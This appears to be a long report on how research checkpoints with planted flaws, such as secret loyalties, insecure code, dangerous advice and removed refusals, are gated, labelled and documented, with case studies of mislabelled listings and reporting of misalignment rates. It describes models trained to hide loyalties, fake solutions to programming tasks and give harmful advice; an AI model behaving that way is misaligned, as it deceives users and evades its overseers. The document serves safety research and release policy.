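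Gated access failed to contain LLaMA, the predecessor of Meta's Llama models. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers case by case, under a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies or download tools, but the weights stayed in circulation. Meta may have vetted nearly every applicant well, but a single recipient was enough to make the weights public. Every recipient had the same files, and unless a provider marks each copy differently, a list of recipients can't identify the one who leaked.

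Medical researchers have longer experience of sharing sensitive material. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms for datasets from fitness trackers and phones. Some datasets need only registration or a light request, while others need a full review of the project. A third group can be used only by approved users on a research platform. Schuetz and colleagues object that working on a platform makes it hard to train large models, and they distribute their own dataset under a click-through agreement. They have an interest in making their dataset look convenient, but the platform requirement does hinder research.

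Schuetz and colleagues could also base their choice on participants' consent, a basis that publishers of weights lack. Participants in the study had decided whether to share their data with Stanford alone or with qualified researchers worldwide, so the team could release data from 11,894 of the 16,993 users. A model organism has no comparable participants to ask, so its publisher alone decides how much protection it needs.

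### Hosted access for vetted users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was for general use and Mythos 5 was only for vetted partners (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that their safeguards distinguish the two. Fable 5 has classifiers that divert requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards lifted for organisations that defend important software.

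Hosted access lets a provider adjust permissions to each user's job. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the hacking safeguards. It also required all traffic on both models to be stored for 30 days, to look for attacks spread over many requests. The company promised to log every time its staff read the data, and not to train new models on it.

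Anthropic soon had to use its power to withdraw a model. On 12 June the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either version, after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after a separate approval on 26 June.

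No publisher of downloadable weights could have complied with that order. But customers who had done nothing wrong lost the model for more than two weeks. A researcher halfway through an experiment would have had to stop, but could have continued with a local copy.

Even a host doesn't always keep a full record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, 30-day storage was still the default in November 2026, but some security customers could keep existing agreements that Anthropic would store none of their data. Anthropic was preparing a system to run automated monitoring on data in the customer's own storage. By that month, organisations could apply through two standing verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists.

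Chat-only access limits safety research mainly because many auditing tools don't work through a chat window. A provider could let approved researchers run their own code on the machines that hold the weights without letting them copy the weights, much as some medical platforms do with patient data. This would suit a helpful-only variant of a leading model better than a download would, though someone would have to pay for the computers and check the code.

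### What a conference asks of authors

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with every submission and rejects papers that lack one. In item 11 of the 2026 checklist, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The guidance suggests usage guidelines, restrictions on access or safety filters, and item 10 mentions gated release as a way to reduce harm.

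Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. They judge for themselves whether their model is high-risk, and a "no" or "N/A" is generally not grounds for rejection, so the item is more a prompt to think than a rule. But reviewers see the answer and it appears in the final paper, so an author who published a dangerous model without safeguards would at least have to explain why in public.

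The conference's Code of Ethics calls for controlled release of high-risk models, for example by making users accept a code of conduct. It also calls for authors to make weights and code accessible so that outsiders can examine the work. A click-through gate satisfies both provisions with almost no effort from the author, which may be part of its appeal.

### Whether gates stop only honest users

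For the most part, click-through gates stop only honest users, since someone who plans to misuse a model can lie on the form or find a copy elsewhere. The LLaMA leak shows that careful vetting can fail too.

But honest people can also cause harm with diagnostic checkpoints. A developer who mistakes a model organism for an ordinary fine-tune has no reason to lie and would probably heed a clear warning. A gate is a reasonable precaution against such mistakes, even if a criminal could easily pass it. It protects far less against deliberate misuse, which is the main worry with a helpful-only variant of a strong model.

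Defenders of gates also point out that they create a record of who downloads a model. A publisher can use this record to warn users about a fault, as the Apertus team intends, and a researcher can use it to see who is using a model organism. It is poor evidence against a wrongdoer, who can register under a false name. Some people will also not want to give their details to a stranger, and the publisher has to keep those details safe.

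Deterrence is harder to judge because a publisher sees the requests but not the visitors who gave up. A login and a form probably put off some people who are merely curious, especially if an equally good model is available without them. They also put off some legitimate researchers, and the access list can't show which group is larger.

The legal argument is the strongest of the three. Recorded assent makes it difficult for a user to deny knowing the terms, and written terms give a publisher something to cite when asking a host to remove a repost. But a contract normally binds only the people who accepted it. Against someone who finds a leaked copy, the publisher has to rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A website may remove the files anyway to avoid a dispute. A licence like Apache 2.0 allows reposting, so the publisher has much less basis for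 objecting.

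## Not-for-deployment labels and what becomes of them

A gate works only on the page where its author set it up, while a label can in principle accompany the model anywhere. Someone who finds the same model on another website sees whatever warning the people there passed on.

### Where publishers put the label

The simplest label is a sentence in the model card. The Hub displays a card's prose without interpreting it, so the label works only if somebody reads it. The researchers who trained the insecure-code version of Qwen-Coder used this kind of label. On 27 February 2025, their card on Hugging Face named the paper, the base model and the training data, and stated that the model was "not suited for production workloads". They had left the metadata empty, which gave more protection than the warning did, because the Hub could not offer the model through its own inference service without a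 tag naming the software library that runs it.

Text in an access gate, like the Secret Loyalties conditions, is better timed because people see it just before they download. The software requires users to click to accept the conditions but does not interpret them. Once a user has accepted, a script with that user's token can fetch the files without displaying anything.

A repository name is harder to lose because people need it to find and load the model. Software can search names for words like "insecure" or "secret-loyalty", but these words have no agreed meaning. "Insecure", for example, could also describe a model that detects insecure code.

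Metadata is the part of a model card intended for software. In June 2026, Hugging Face's guide let authors add any tag to the standard fields, but it described no field or tag for a model that nobody should deploy. An author could invent a "do-not-deploy" tag, but other developers would have no reason to make their software check for it. The closest tag in the guide was "not-for-all-audiences", which makes the Hub show a notice that visitors must click through to see the card.

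The task field may even undermine a not-for-deployment label. For models in the widely used Transformers format, the Hub infers the task from a configuration file and uses that task to choose the test widget and the programming interface. A model organism normally has the same kind of configuration file as the chat model it came from, so the Hub presumably assigns both the same task.

A publisher can also limit the intended use without ruling out deployment. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two open-weight models that classify content under a policy the user supplies. OpenAI recommends using them only for this, and using the original gpt-oss models to talk to end users. Because anyone can turn an open model into a chatbot despite this advice, OpenAI also tested how safely the two classifiers behaved in chat. A team that publishes a model organism can't reassure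 people in the same way, because the model ought to fail such a test.

### From one line to explicit instructions

"Not suited for production workloads" is a weak warning, because a developer could take it to mean that the model is slow or unfinished. The only clue on the card that the model may give harmful answers is the paper's title, which includes the phrase "broadly misaligned LLMs".

"Research purposes only" is just as vague about the reason. joyousprince's *Update README.md*, a recorded change to a model card, added this phrase under a new heading on ethical considerations. The card already had a non-commercial licence. The same sentence would fit almost any academic model, so readers can't use it to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one. Anyone who copied the card before this edit has a version without the phrase.

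The card for Hugging Face's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* is more informative. It describes the models as "research artifacts" and "toy, low-stakes organisms", and says the author planted in them a preference for a brand of soft drink and a belief that *Shrek* is the best film.

The most explicit wording is in the Hugging Face card for *em-unsafe_diy-narrow*, an adapter that makes Qwen3-14B give dangerous advice about home repairs. The author tells readers not to deploy the model, serve it to users or act on its advice, and explains that the advice sounds confident and plausible. This bluntness is appropriate because the author penalised the model during training for departing from the original on general questions, so that the bad advice would stay within home repair. A developer who tried the model on a few other topics would probably find nothing wrong, and the card would be their only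 warning.

A publisher can't always name the flaw, as in the Secret Loyalties challenge, but can still warn that there may be one.

### What Featherless did with the cards

Featherless is an inference service that runs published models on its own computers for customers. On 24 April 2026 its catalogue included a 70-billion-parameter model organism with a "Start Chat" button. Featherless' *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-secret-loyalty* described the model as "intended for general language generation tasks", but noted that its name suggested some undisclosed application. The name matches one of the AuditBench recipes, which is for teaching a model a secret loyalty through invented documents.

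The description seems to have gone wrong because the card was nearly empty. In a longer account of the same model, stored in February 2026, Featherless reported that the card had "More Information Needed" where the developer and training method should have been. It listed the intended uses and risks as unknown and urged users to test the model thoroughly before deploying it. The phrase probably came from a template. Hugging Face offers a button that fills a new card with placeholders, and an author who doesn't replace them publishes a card with headings but no content.

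Featherless described one model as "designed for general-purpose conversational AI" (*introspection-auditing/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-transcripts-contextual-optimism*, 2026), but said of a related model only that its card gave no details of its main uses (*Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-prism4-synth-doc-reward-wireheading*, as stored on 1 May 2026). Featherless doesn't explain in the listings how it writes its descriptions, but this inconsistency would be expected if a language model wrote them and sometimes guessed when a card lacked this information.

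The warning on the insecure-code model was better preserved. In the copy stored on 3 May 2026, Featherless' *emergent-misalignment/Qwen-Coder-Insecure* (2025) explained that researchers had made the model to study misalignment. It kept the warning against production use and extended it to anything that needs secure and reliable output. Featherless' listing for a model trained on bad medical advice likewise called it a research artifact. A handful of listings can't establish a rule, but one plain sentence in the original card seems to have been enough for the warning to carry over.

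Featherless still offered the insecure-code model to its customers. This may be consistent with the label, which rules out production use but not research. A student without the hardware to run a 32.8-billion-parameter model might find a hosted copy useful.

### One wrong description on several models

A label can also remain in place when the information around it is wrong. On 31 May 2026, Featherless' *model-organisms-for-real/gemma-3-1b-narrow-sft-military-hh-rlhf-benign50* (2026) described a "letter organism", a model that starts its answers with certain letters unusually often, and gave its base model as AI2's OLMo 2. The model's name suggests a different base, Google's Gemma 3, and a flaw related to the military.

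The account belongs to a project described in full in *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. None of the quirks involves letters. Their Gemma models start from gemma-3-1b-it. A model with a similar "military-hh-rlhf" name is listed on Hugging Face under the heading "Military Submarine", so the model on Featherless very likely has the submarine quirk.

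The mistake probably began in the original cards. Featherless' listings for *model-organisms-for-real/gemma-3-1b-italian-food-posthoc-fd-unmixed* (2026) and *model-organisms-for-real/gemma-3-1b-military-submarine-posthoc-fd-mixed* (2026) describe the same letter bias. The submarine listing also repeats the first one's training settings, including the learning rate. Someone guessing from the models' names would not have come up with a letter bias for both. It is more likely that someone on the project reused a card they had written for an earlier model, which would be an easy mistake in a project that released more than 150 models. The listings alone don't prove this, since Featherless could have attached one stored description to several models.

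All these listings present the models as research tools, so they keep the most important part of the label. The errors are more of a problem for researchers. Featherless' *model-organisms-for-real/gemma-3-1b-narrow-sft-military-hh-rlhf* (2026) suggests checking for the bias by counting the first letters of the model's answers. Someone who tried this on a submarine model would find nothing and might conclude that the training had failed. Szablewski and colleagues found that the way a model acquired its quirk strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can detect it. A card that gives the wrong training method could therefore spoil a comparison between tools.

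### Mislabelling and harm

These cases are evidence of mislabelling but not of harm. None of the listings includes a report of anyone building a product on a model organism by mistake or acting on its bad advice. On 11 February 2026 the secret-loyalty model had no user reviews on Featherless, which may mean few people had used it.

The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, though, because harm of this kind would be hard to notice. Researchers design secret loyalties to escape detection, and a customer who received a slanted answer would probably mistake it for an ordinary chatbot error.

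### Copies and derivatives

An exact copy usually keeps its label, because the card is a file in the same repository as the weights. On 13 March 2026, Hugging Face hosted an archive copy of the insecure-code model under another user's account, with the production warning unchanged. But if the original authors wrote a stronger warning or took the model down, the archive copy would stay the same unless its owner changed it.

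Derivatives are different because whoever trains one also writes a new card for it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on the Hub. They used metadata to link models to their parents, then compared the licences and cards of each pair.

Parent and child models had different licences in about 15% of some 320,000 pairs. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness may also explain some of the changes. Featherless listed the mislabelled Gemma organisms under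 Apache 2.0, and an author who reuses another model's card can easily copy its licence field too.

The cards also got shorter, with a parent's card about twice as long as its child's on average. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Training software can fill in a learning rate, but it can't detect that the training data was deliberately bad advice.

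Some authors guard against both problems. The Hugging Face card *scimt dispatch final v1*, which covers a set of research checkpoints derived from Gemma 3, states that Google's restrictions still apply and warns that training software generated the separate card for each checkpoint.

Laufer and colleagues did not count safety warnings, so their results are only indirect evidence of what happens to a not-for-deployment label. A short card may link to a fuller one, and most of the parent models presumably had no such label. The study also misses derivatives with no recorded parent.

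Legally required notices also often go missing. Permissive licences such as MIT require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Even when a model had both the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Yet 74.2% of the applications had complete paperwork of their own, so software developers evidently know how to do it. A not-for-deployment sentence is often only advice, and there is little reason to expect people to preserve it more carefully than a notice the licence requires.

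Bans on particular uses do no better. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that machine-learning licences, which may prohibit uses such as surveillance, were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. That figure probably overstates the problem, because developers normally choose a licence for their own code, and a different licence on the application doesn't prove that they ignored the model's terms.

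### What a machine-readable label would need

A written label can warn a careful developer and give a hosting company a reason to add a notice or decline the model. It doesn't help the customers of a finished product, who never see the model card, and it doesn't help when a program picks a model by its task and size.

For software to act on the label, the Hub would need a standard field with a few agreed values, perhaps one for models with planted flaws and another for models with weakened refusals. The website would also have to respond when an author fills in the field, for example by showing a click-through notice, as it already does for "not-for-all-audiences", and leaving out the chat widget.

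The marking would also have to pass to derivatives. *Don't Trust the Label* urges Hugging Face and GitHub to display the licences of a model's sources automatically, and the Hub could do the same with warnings by following the base-model field. This would work only when authors fill in the field, and optional fields often stay empty. Just 7.1% of models on the Hub declare their training datasets in the metadata. Some derivatives, such as a model retrained to remove the flaw, should lose the warning. A sensible default would be to keep the warning until the new author gives a reason for dropping it.

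Outside the Hub, a label in the model card is easily separated from the model. Publishers could repeat it in the configuration file, which software often reads when it loads a model. Jewitt and colleagues discuss two standards, SPDX and CycloneDX ML-BOM, for machine-readable lists of a product's components, with their origins and licences. A deployment warning would fit in such a list, but they point out that these standards depend on somebody having supplied reliable information.

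Anyone could still delete the marking, so it would prevent mistakes but not deliberate misuse. A standard tag would also make marked models easier to find, including for people who want a model that misbehaves, though names like "Qwen-Coder-Insecure" already allow the same search. This matters more for models with weakened refusals than for one that keeps bringing up submarines, because a reliable tag would effectively be a public index of models that are easier to misuse.

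## What model cards say about altered checkpoints, and whether it holds

A not-for-deployment label identifies uses of a checkpoint to avoid. A researcher studying the checkpoint also needs to know what the alteration changed, by how much, and whether someone else would get the same measurements.

### What a user needs to know

The card should name the exact base model and version, since every comparison depends on them, and give the training data and settings so that others can repeat the work. It should describe the intended behaviour and state how often it appears, on which questions and under which scoring rule. If a particular word or topic is meant to trigger the behaviour, the card should also give the rate without that trigger. It should include the unaltered model's rate too, since an ordinary model may also show the behaviour, for example by flattering its users. Finally, it should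 report unintended side effects, such as lost knowledge or garbled conversation.

Researchers often don't report the side effects of altering a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tabulated what eleven earlier projects had measured. All eleven reported how often the planted behaviour appeared. Only four fully reported a test of general knowledge, and none fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation. The table slightly understates AuditBench's reporting, because Sheshadri and colleagues mention checks for damaged instruction-following in an appendix.

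The omission can mislead people who test auditing tools. Wang and colleagues compared two models that other researchers had trained to hold false beliefs about baking cakes. Both showed the beliefs 71% of the time, but in ordinary chat one answered normally and the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, produced words related to the false beliefs more often in the model that answered normally. Someone who knew only the 71% figure might blame the tool for its poor result on the damaged model.

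Two cards for models trained on bad examples show how much model cards vary in detail. *Qwen Coder Insecure*, the original card for the insecure-code model, is three sentences long. The Hugging Face card for em-unsafe_diy-narrow, the model that gives dangerous home-repair advice, is among the most thorough.

| Information | Insecure-code card | Home-repair card |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Yes |
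| Training data | Name only | Name, size, how it was made and where to request it |
| Training settings | No | Yes |
| Intended behaviour | Only in the title of the paper | Yes |
| Rate and scoring rule | No | Yes, except for the name of the judge |
| Unaltered model's rate | No | Yes |
| Side effects | No | Coherence and behaviour on general questions |

### The home-repair card

The account cds-jb made the model by fine-tuning an adapter for Qwen3-14B on 6,000 home-repair exchanges generated by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The card gives the learning rate, the batch size and the adapter's dimensions, and links to the training script.

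cds-jb tested the model with eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and eight matching questions rewritten to be about home repair. The model answered each question 50 times, giving 400 answers per set. A judge model then scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it is free of harmful intent or advice) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

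By this rule, 28.7% of the home-repair answers were misaligned, or about 115 of the 400. On the general questions the rate was 0.3%, or about one answer. The unaltered Qwen3-14B scored 0.0% on both sets.

The 28.7% applies only to eight unusual questions, one of which is about being fed up with a husband who does DIY. A plain home repair question, such as how to wire a lamp, might get dangerous advice more often or less often.

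cds-jb puts general rates below 2% down to mistakes by the judge. That is a sensible reading of one answer in 400, but it can't establish that the model is safe outside home repair. Even if all 400 answers were independent, a true rate of up to about 1.4% would be compatible with a single hit. They aren't independent either, because they come from only eight questions, and a ninth might trigger the behaviour often. cds-jb partly allows for this by calculating the error bars from whole questions, not individual answers.

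### What moving the cut-offs would do

Raising the alignment cut-off from 30 to 40 would count milder answers as misaligned, so the rate could only rise or stay the same. Lowering it to 20 would have the opposite effect. The home-repair rate could be quite sensitive to the cut-off, because a judge may give a middling score to bad advice in a calm and helpful tone. The card does not show how the scores are distributed, so readers can't work out the rate at another cut-off. A higher cut-off might also count some of the base model's answers as misaligned, which would change the comparison.

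The coherence cut-off is there because a judge may give gibberish a low alignment score. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that without the cut-off, the misalignment rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent.

Raising that minimum can only reduce the number of misaligned answers, but the rate may still go up if the researcher divides by coherent answers only. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are coherent and 20 of those are misaligned. The rate is 20% of all answers or 25% of coherent ones. If a stricter minimum removes another 20 answers, two of them misaligned, the rate becomes 18% of all answers or 30% of coherent ones. The card doesn't specify which rate cds-jb calculated. The choice hardly matters for the general questions, because the average coherence was 98 out of 100, so at most 4% of the answers can have scored 50 or below.

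Comparisons seem to depend less on the choice of cut-off than single rates do. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a test on 509,453 scored answers from models before and after a further round of training. The researchers recalculated the misalignment rates with alignment cut-offs from 20 to 40. At every cut-off, the direction of the change stayed the same in more than 96% of the runs.

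The choice of judge may matter more than either cut-off. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* compares how three judges scored the same 400 answers, from a model trained on risky financial advice, under the usual rule. The misalignment rates were 9.85% with a version of GPT-4o, 5.75% with an open-weight OpenAI model and 0.5% with a small Llama model. The published rate for the same model was about 21.5%, but it came from a different set of answers and an older version of GPT-4o that the author could no longer use.

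This undermines the home-repair card's claim that its numbers are comparable with the published ones. cds-jb bases that claim on having reused the scoring instructions from earlier research word for word, but the numbers are comparable only if the judge is the same too, and the card doesn't name it. Naming the judge and its version would take one line, and publishing the raw answers would let anyone rescore them.

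### Why the matched twin matters

em-unsafe_diy-narrow is one of a pair. cds-jb trained its twin on the same data with the same settings, but without the penalty that keeps the narrow model's bad advice within home repair. That penalty grows as the model's word probabilities on a separate set of harmless general answers move away from the base model's. Without it, the twin gave misaligned answers to the general questions 19.8% of the time.

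The twin's result shows that the eight general questions and the judge can detect broad misalignment. Without it, the 0.3% could simply reflect a test that never finds anything. The pair is also useful for testing auditing tools. If a tool reports broad misalignment in both models, it has probably detected the home-repair data they share rather than the difference in how they behave elsewhere.

The twin can't show what harmless training would have done, and harmless training can produce a surprisingly high misalignment score. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports on models trained on two harmless subjects, aesthetic preferences and toilet humour. Under the same cut-offs, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers counted as misaligned. The insecure-code version of Qwen-Coder scored only about 6%, so a small rate is hard to interpret without a model trained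 on harmless data for comparison.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built such controls for 12 of the 13 harmful datasets they tested. Each control model learned from the same questions as its harmful counterpart, but with good answers, and showed almost no misalignment. They also replaced the single rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate often scored quite differently on these behaviours, so a figure like 19.8% doesn't show what kind of harm to expect.

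Other pages by cds-jb show that twins don't always differ so clearly. In a similar pair trained on bad driving advice, the narrow model still gave misaligned answers to 5.0% of general questions, against 19.5% for the broad one (*em reckless driving narrow*). In *Emergent Misalignment Organisms*, which describes the training data, cds-jb explains that the harmless answers supplied with earlier research had let the narrow models' bad behaviour spread beyond their training topic, so cds-jb wrote 1,500 new ones about values and identity. The home-repair card names a file that doesn't match the new set. It may be the same data under another name, but someone who followed the card could use the old answers and get a model that misbehaves more on other topics.

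### Seven of thirteen AuditBench models

Outsiders can check a card's account by running the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this for 13 AuditBench models, each with a different planted behaviour. They wanted clear examples on which to try a new auditing method, so they fixed two criteria in advance:

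- the model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of answers to prompts designed to trigger it;
- the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap between its rate and that of ordinary Qwen3-14B had to exceed 20 percentage points.

A model can fail the second criterion even if it shows the behaviour much more often than ordinary Qwen. If the model shows it on 60 of 100 prompts and ordinary Qwen on 30, the gap is 30 points, but the confidence interval runs from about 17 to 43, so the model fails.

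The seven models that passed each had a different behaviour: scepticism about AI regulation, concern for animals, undue praise for Anthropic researchers, inventing citations, encouraging emotional attachment, defending objects, or faking solutions to impossible programming tasks. The six that failed were supposed to insert messages about AI welfare into data, defer to mistaken users, flatter, write reward functions that are easy to cheat, favour Russia, or promote themselves.

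This is consistent with the AuditBench paper, in which Sheshadri and colleagues reported that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than untrained Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model 50 scenarios and counted the answers that a judge scored at least 5 out of 10. A model whose rate rose from 5% to 40% would fit their description and still fail Kane and colleagues' first criterion.

The base model was also different. Kane and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen versions, and a behaviour that takes hold in a model with 70 billion parameters may be weaker in one with 14 billion. There is some evidence for this. The AuditBench investigator reliably identified flattery and self-promotion in the Llama versions through ordinary conversation, yet the Qwen versions of both failed the audit. Alternatively, ordinary Qwen may already flatter people so much that training could not make the altered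 version different enough. Some of the other behaviours that failed, such as the slight preference for Russia, were designed to be subtle.

A model whose altered behaviour is subtle can still be a useful test if its users know how subtle it is. If a researcher's detection tool finds nothing in the Qwen model that is supposed to favour Russia, the researcher needs to know how often that checkpoint favours Russia and how often the unaltered model does, not just that the training worked across the collection in general.

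### The insecure-code model that gave normal answers

EleutherAI retrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code and published the result under the same name as the original researchers' model, Qwen-Coder-Insecure. EleutherAI reports on the model card that its version does not give misaligned answers to the original questions, "for reasons we don't currently understand". This disclosure is frank, and anyone who picked the model by name would need it. But the card omits the training settings, the misalignment rates and the judge used to score answers, so outsiders can only guess at the cause.

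The effect may be fragile in a model of this size. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so once, including Llama 3.1 70B, which showed a significant effect with only one seed. Repeating EleutherAI's training with a new seed might therefore change the result.

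Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the wider misalignment began late, after the models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-coding skill. Slightly shorter training or a lower learning rate could produce a model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves well.

Another possibility is a difference in the training software. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a personal blog post, describes another failed attempt to reproduce the result with the same base model, though it failed in a different way. The retrained model answered 57% of the questions with computer code, even when asked how to make a quick buck. The judge marked many of these answers as misaligned because the code was insecure. Removing them eliminated most of the difference between this model and one trained on secure code. The standard procedure, set out in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment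 During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), excludes code answers and refusals before calculating the rate of misaligned answers.

The blogger blames compressing the base model to 4-bit precision and training a small adapter instead of the full weights. Compression is a plausible cause, but the adapter is a weaker explanation because Schreiber and Goldstein describe the original experiment as using an adapter of the same dimensions. The research organisation FAR.AI also worked with this base model, using the original training code. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, FAR.AI reports that it saw no effect from a second dataset, "evil numbers", and so continued with insecure code alone, which implies that the effect did appear with insecure code. The original training code may therefore matter more than anyone has documented.

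Differences in scoring could also explain part of the gap. The three judges' scores for the financial model were far apart, so a stricter judge could have missed most of an effect as small as the original one. EleutherAI could test this by scoring both Qwen-Coder-Insecure models with the same judge.

The model may also be misaligned in a way the questions don't bring out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o that researchers trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. One of these gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but with a system prompt about coding it gave substantial numbers of them on two of the eight questions. EleutherAI's card doesn't mention any such second stage of training, so this explanation seems less likely than an unlucky or slightly different run. The weights are public, though, so it would be easy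 to check by adding a coding prompt.

### Side effects outside the intended change

A card may describe the intended behaviour correctly and still miss other changes. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, retrained models to show four of the AuditBench behaviours, using the method based on invented documents. The documents described companies and people that don't exist, and the models became worse at telling fiction from fact in general. Ordinary Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, which rose to 55% after the first stage of training. The models also became less consistent in their preferences between pairs of unrelated items. These changes have no obvious connection to the four behaviours, so a description of the planted flaw would give readers no reason to check for them.

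Models with their refusals removed raise the same problem. The obvious figure to put on the card is how often the model still refuses, and a reader may assume that everything else is unchanged. In July 2026, Fafuła tested that assumption in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* by comparing the official versions of models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families with versions that had their refusals removed.

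Each model played a research director at an investment fund. It read analysts' briefs and a debate about a Polish company, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall the next week. With 60 companies, 18 weeks and five attempts at each decision, the four models made 21,600 decisions and never refused. Because the official models already answered every time, the edit had no refusals to remove, and any consistent difference between the versions had to be a side effect.

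The edited models were more optimistic. Edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the official version, and edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had predicted this direction before collecting the data. Both versions read the same briefs, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain it.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence fell by only 0.008 in the edited Gemma and rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen. The official Qwen chose the shortest time horizon, one week, about 95% of the time, while the edited version chose it about 55% of the time. Both edited models wrote longer justifications with fewer words of doubt, although Fafuła treats these results as exploratory. A prediction about very low confidence scores failed because almost no decision had one.

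The edited models still followed instructions well, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. They were no better at predicting prices, either.

The study covers only one task in Polish, over 18 weeks in which the market mostly rose, and one person had edited both models. Fafuła also had no comparison model with an unrelated edit of similar size, so the optimism may come from altering the weights at all rather than from removing refusals. The distinction hardly matters to someone reading a model card, because the model they download is more optimistic either way. But the study gives little reason to expect the same 7- or 12-point difference on another task.

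Fafuła's first attempt with Gemma also shows why a card should list changes to files other than the weights. The edited model came with an outdated version of the chat template, the file that arranges messages into the format the model expects. The outdated template garbled the instructions. Fafuła noticed only after comparing the files and checking the exact text each model had received, then discarded the run and repeated it with the official template. An ordinary user who hit the same fault would probably blame the edit to the weights.

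## How model cards record operating points

Misalignment rates on model-organism cards depend on the cut-offs used to score the answers. A safety classifier's cut-off has more direct consequences because it determines which messages get through. Anyone who downloads a classifier needs to know how it behaves at the cut-off they plan to use.

### From a score to a decision

Shieldstral is a classifier with 3 billion parameters that the French company Mistral released in August 2026. The user gives it a message and a yes/no question, such as whether the message promotes violence. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, calculate a score from the model's raw outputs for the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no:

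score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The software then compares the score with a threshold. It would flag a message with this score at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Other classifiers write a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". They still have an operating point, but the user has no number to adjust.

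On a test set with known answers, every item falls into one of four groups: true positives (TP, harmful and flagged), false negatives (FN, harmful and missed), false positives (FP, harmless but flagged) and true negatives (TN, harmless and let through). The usual measures come from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful items that the classifier catches |
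| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless items that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged items that are harmful |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | A single figure combining precision and recall |

Some authors report specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged items, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls.

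### One million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its operator can choose between two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests flagged | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 19,980 | 1,998 |
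| Precision | 4.5% | 28.6% |
| F1 | 8.7% | 42.1% |

Because 999,000 of the requests are harmless, even a 2% false-positive rate means that more than 95% of the requests flagged at the lower threshold are harmless. If staff review every flagged request, they have 20,930 to read at the lower threshold and 2,798 at the higher one.

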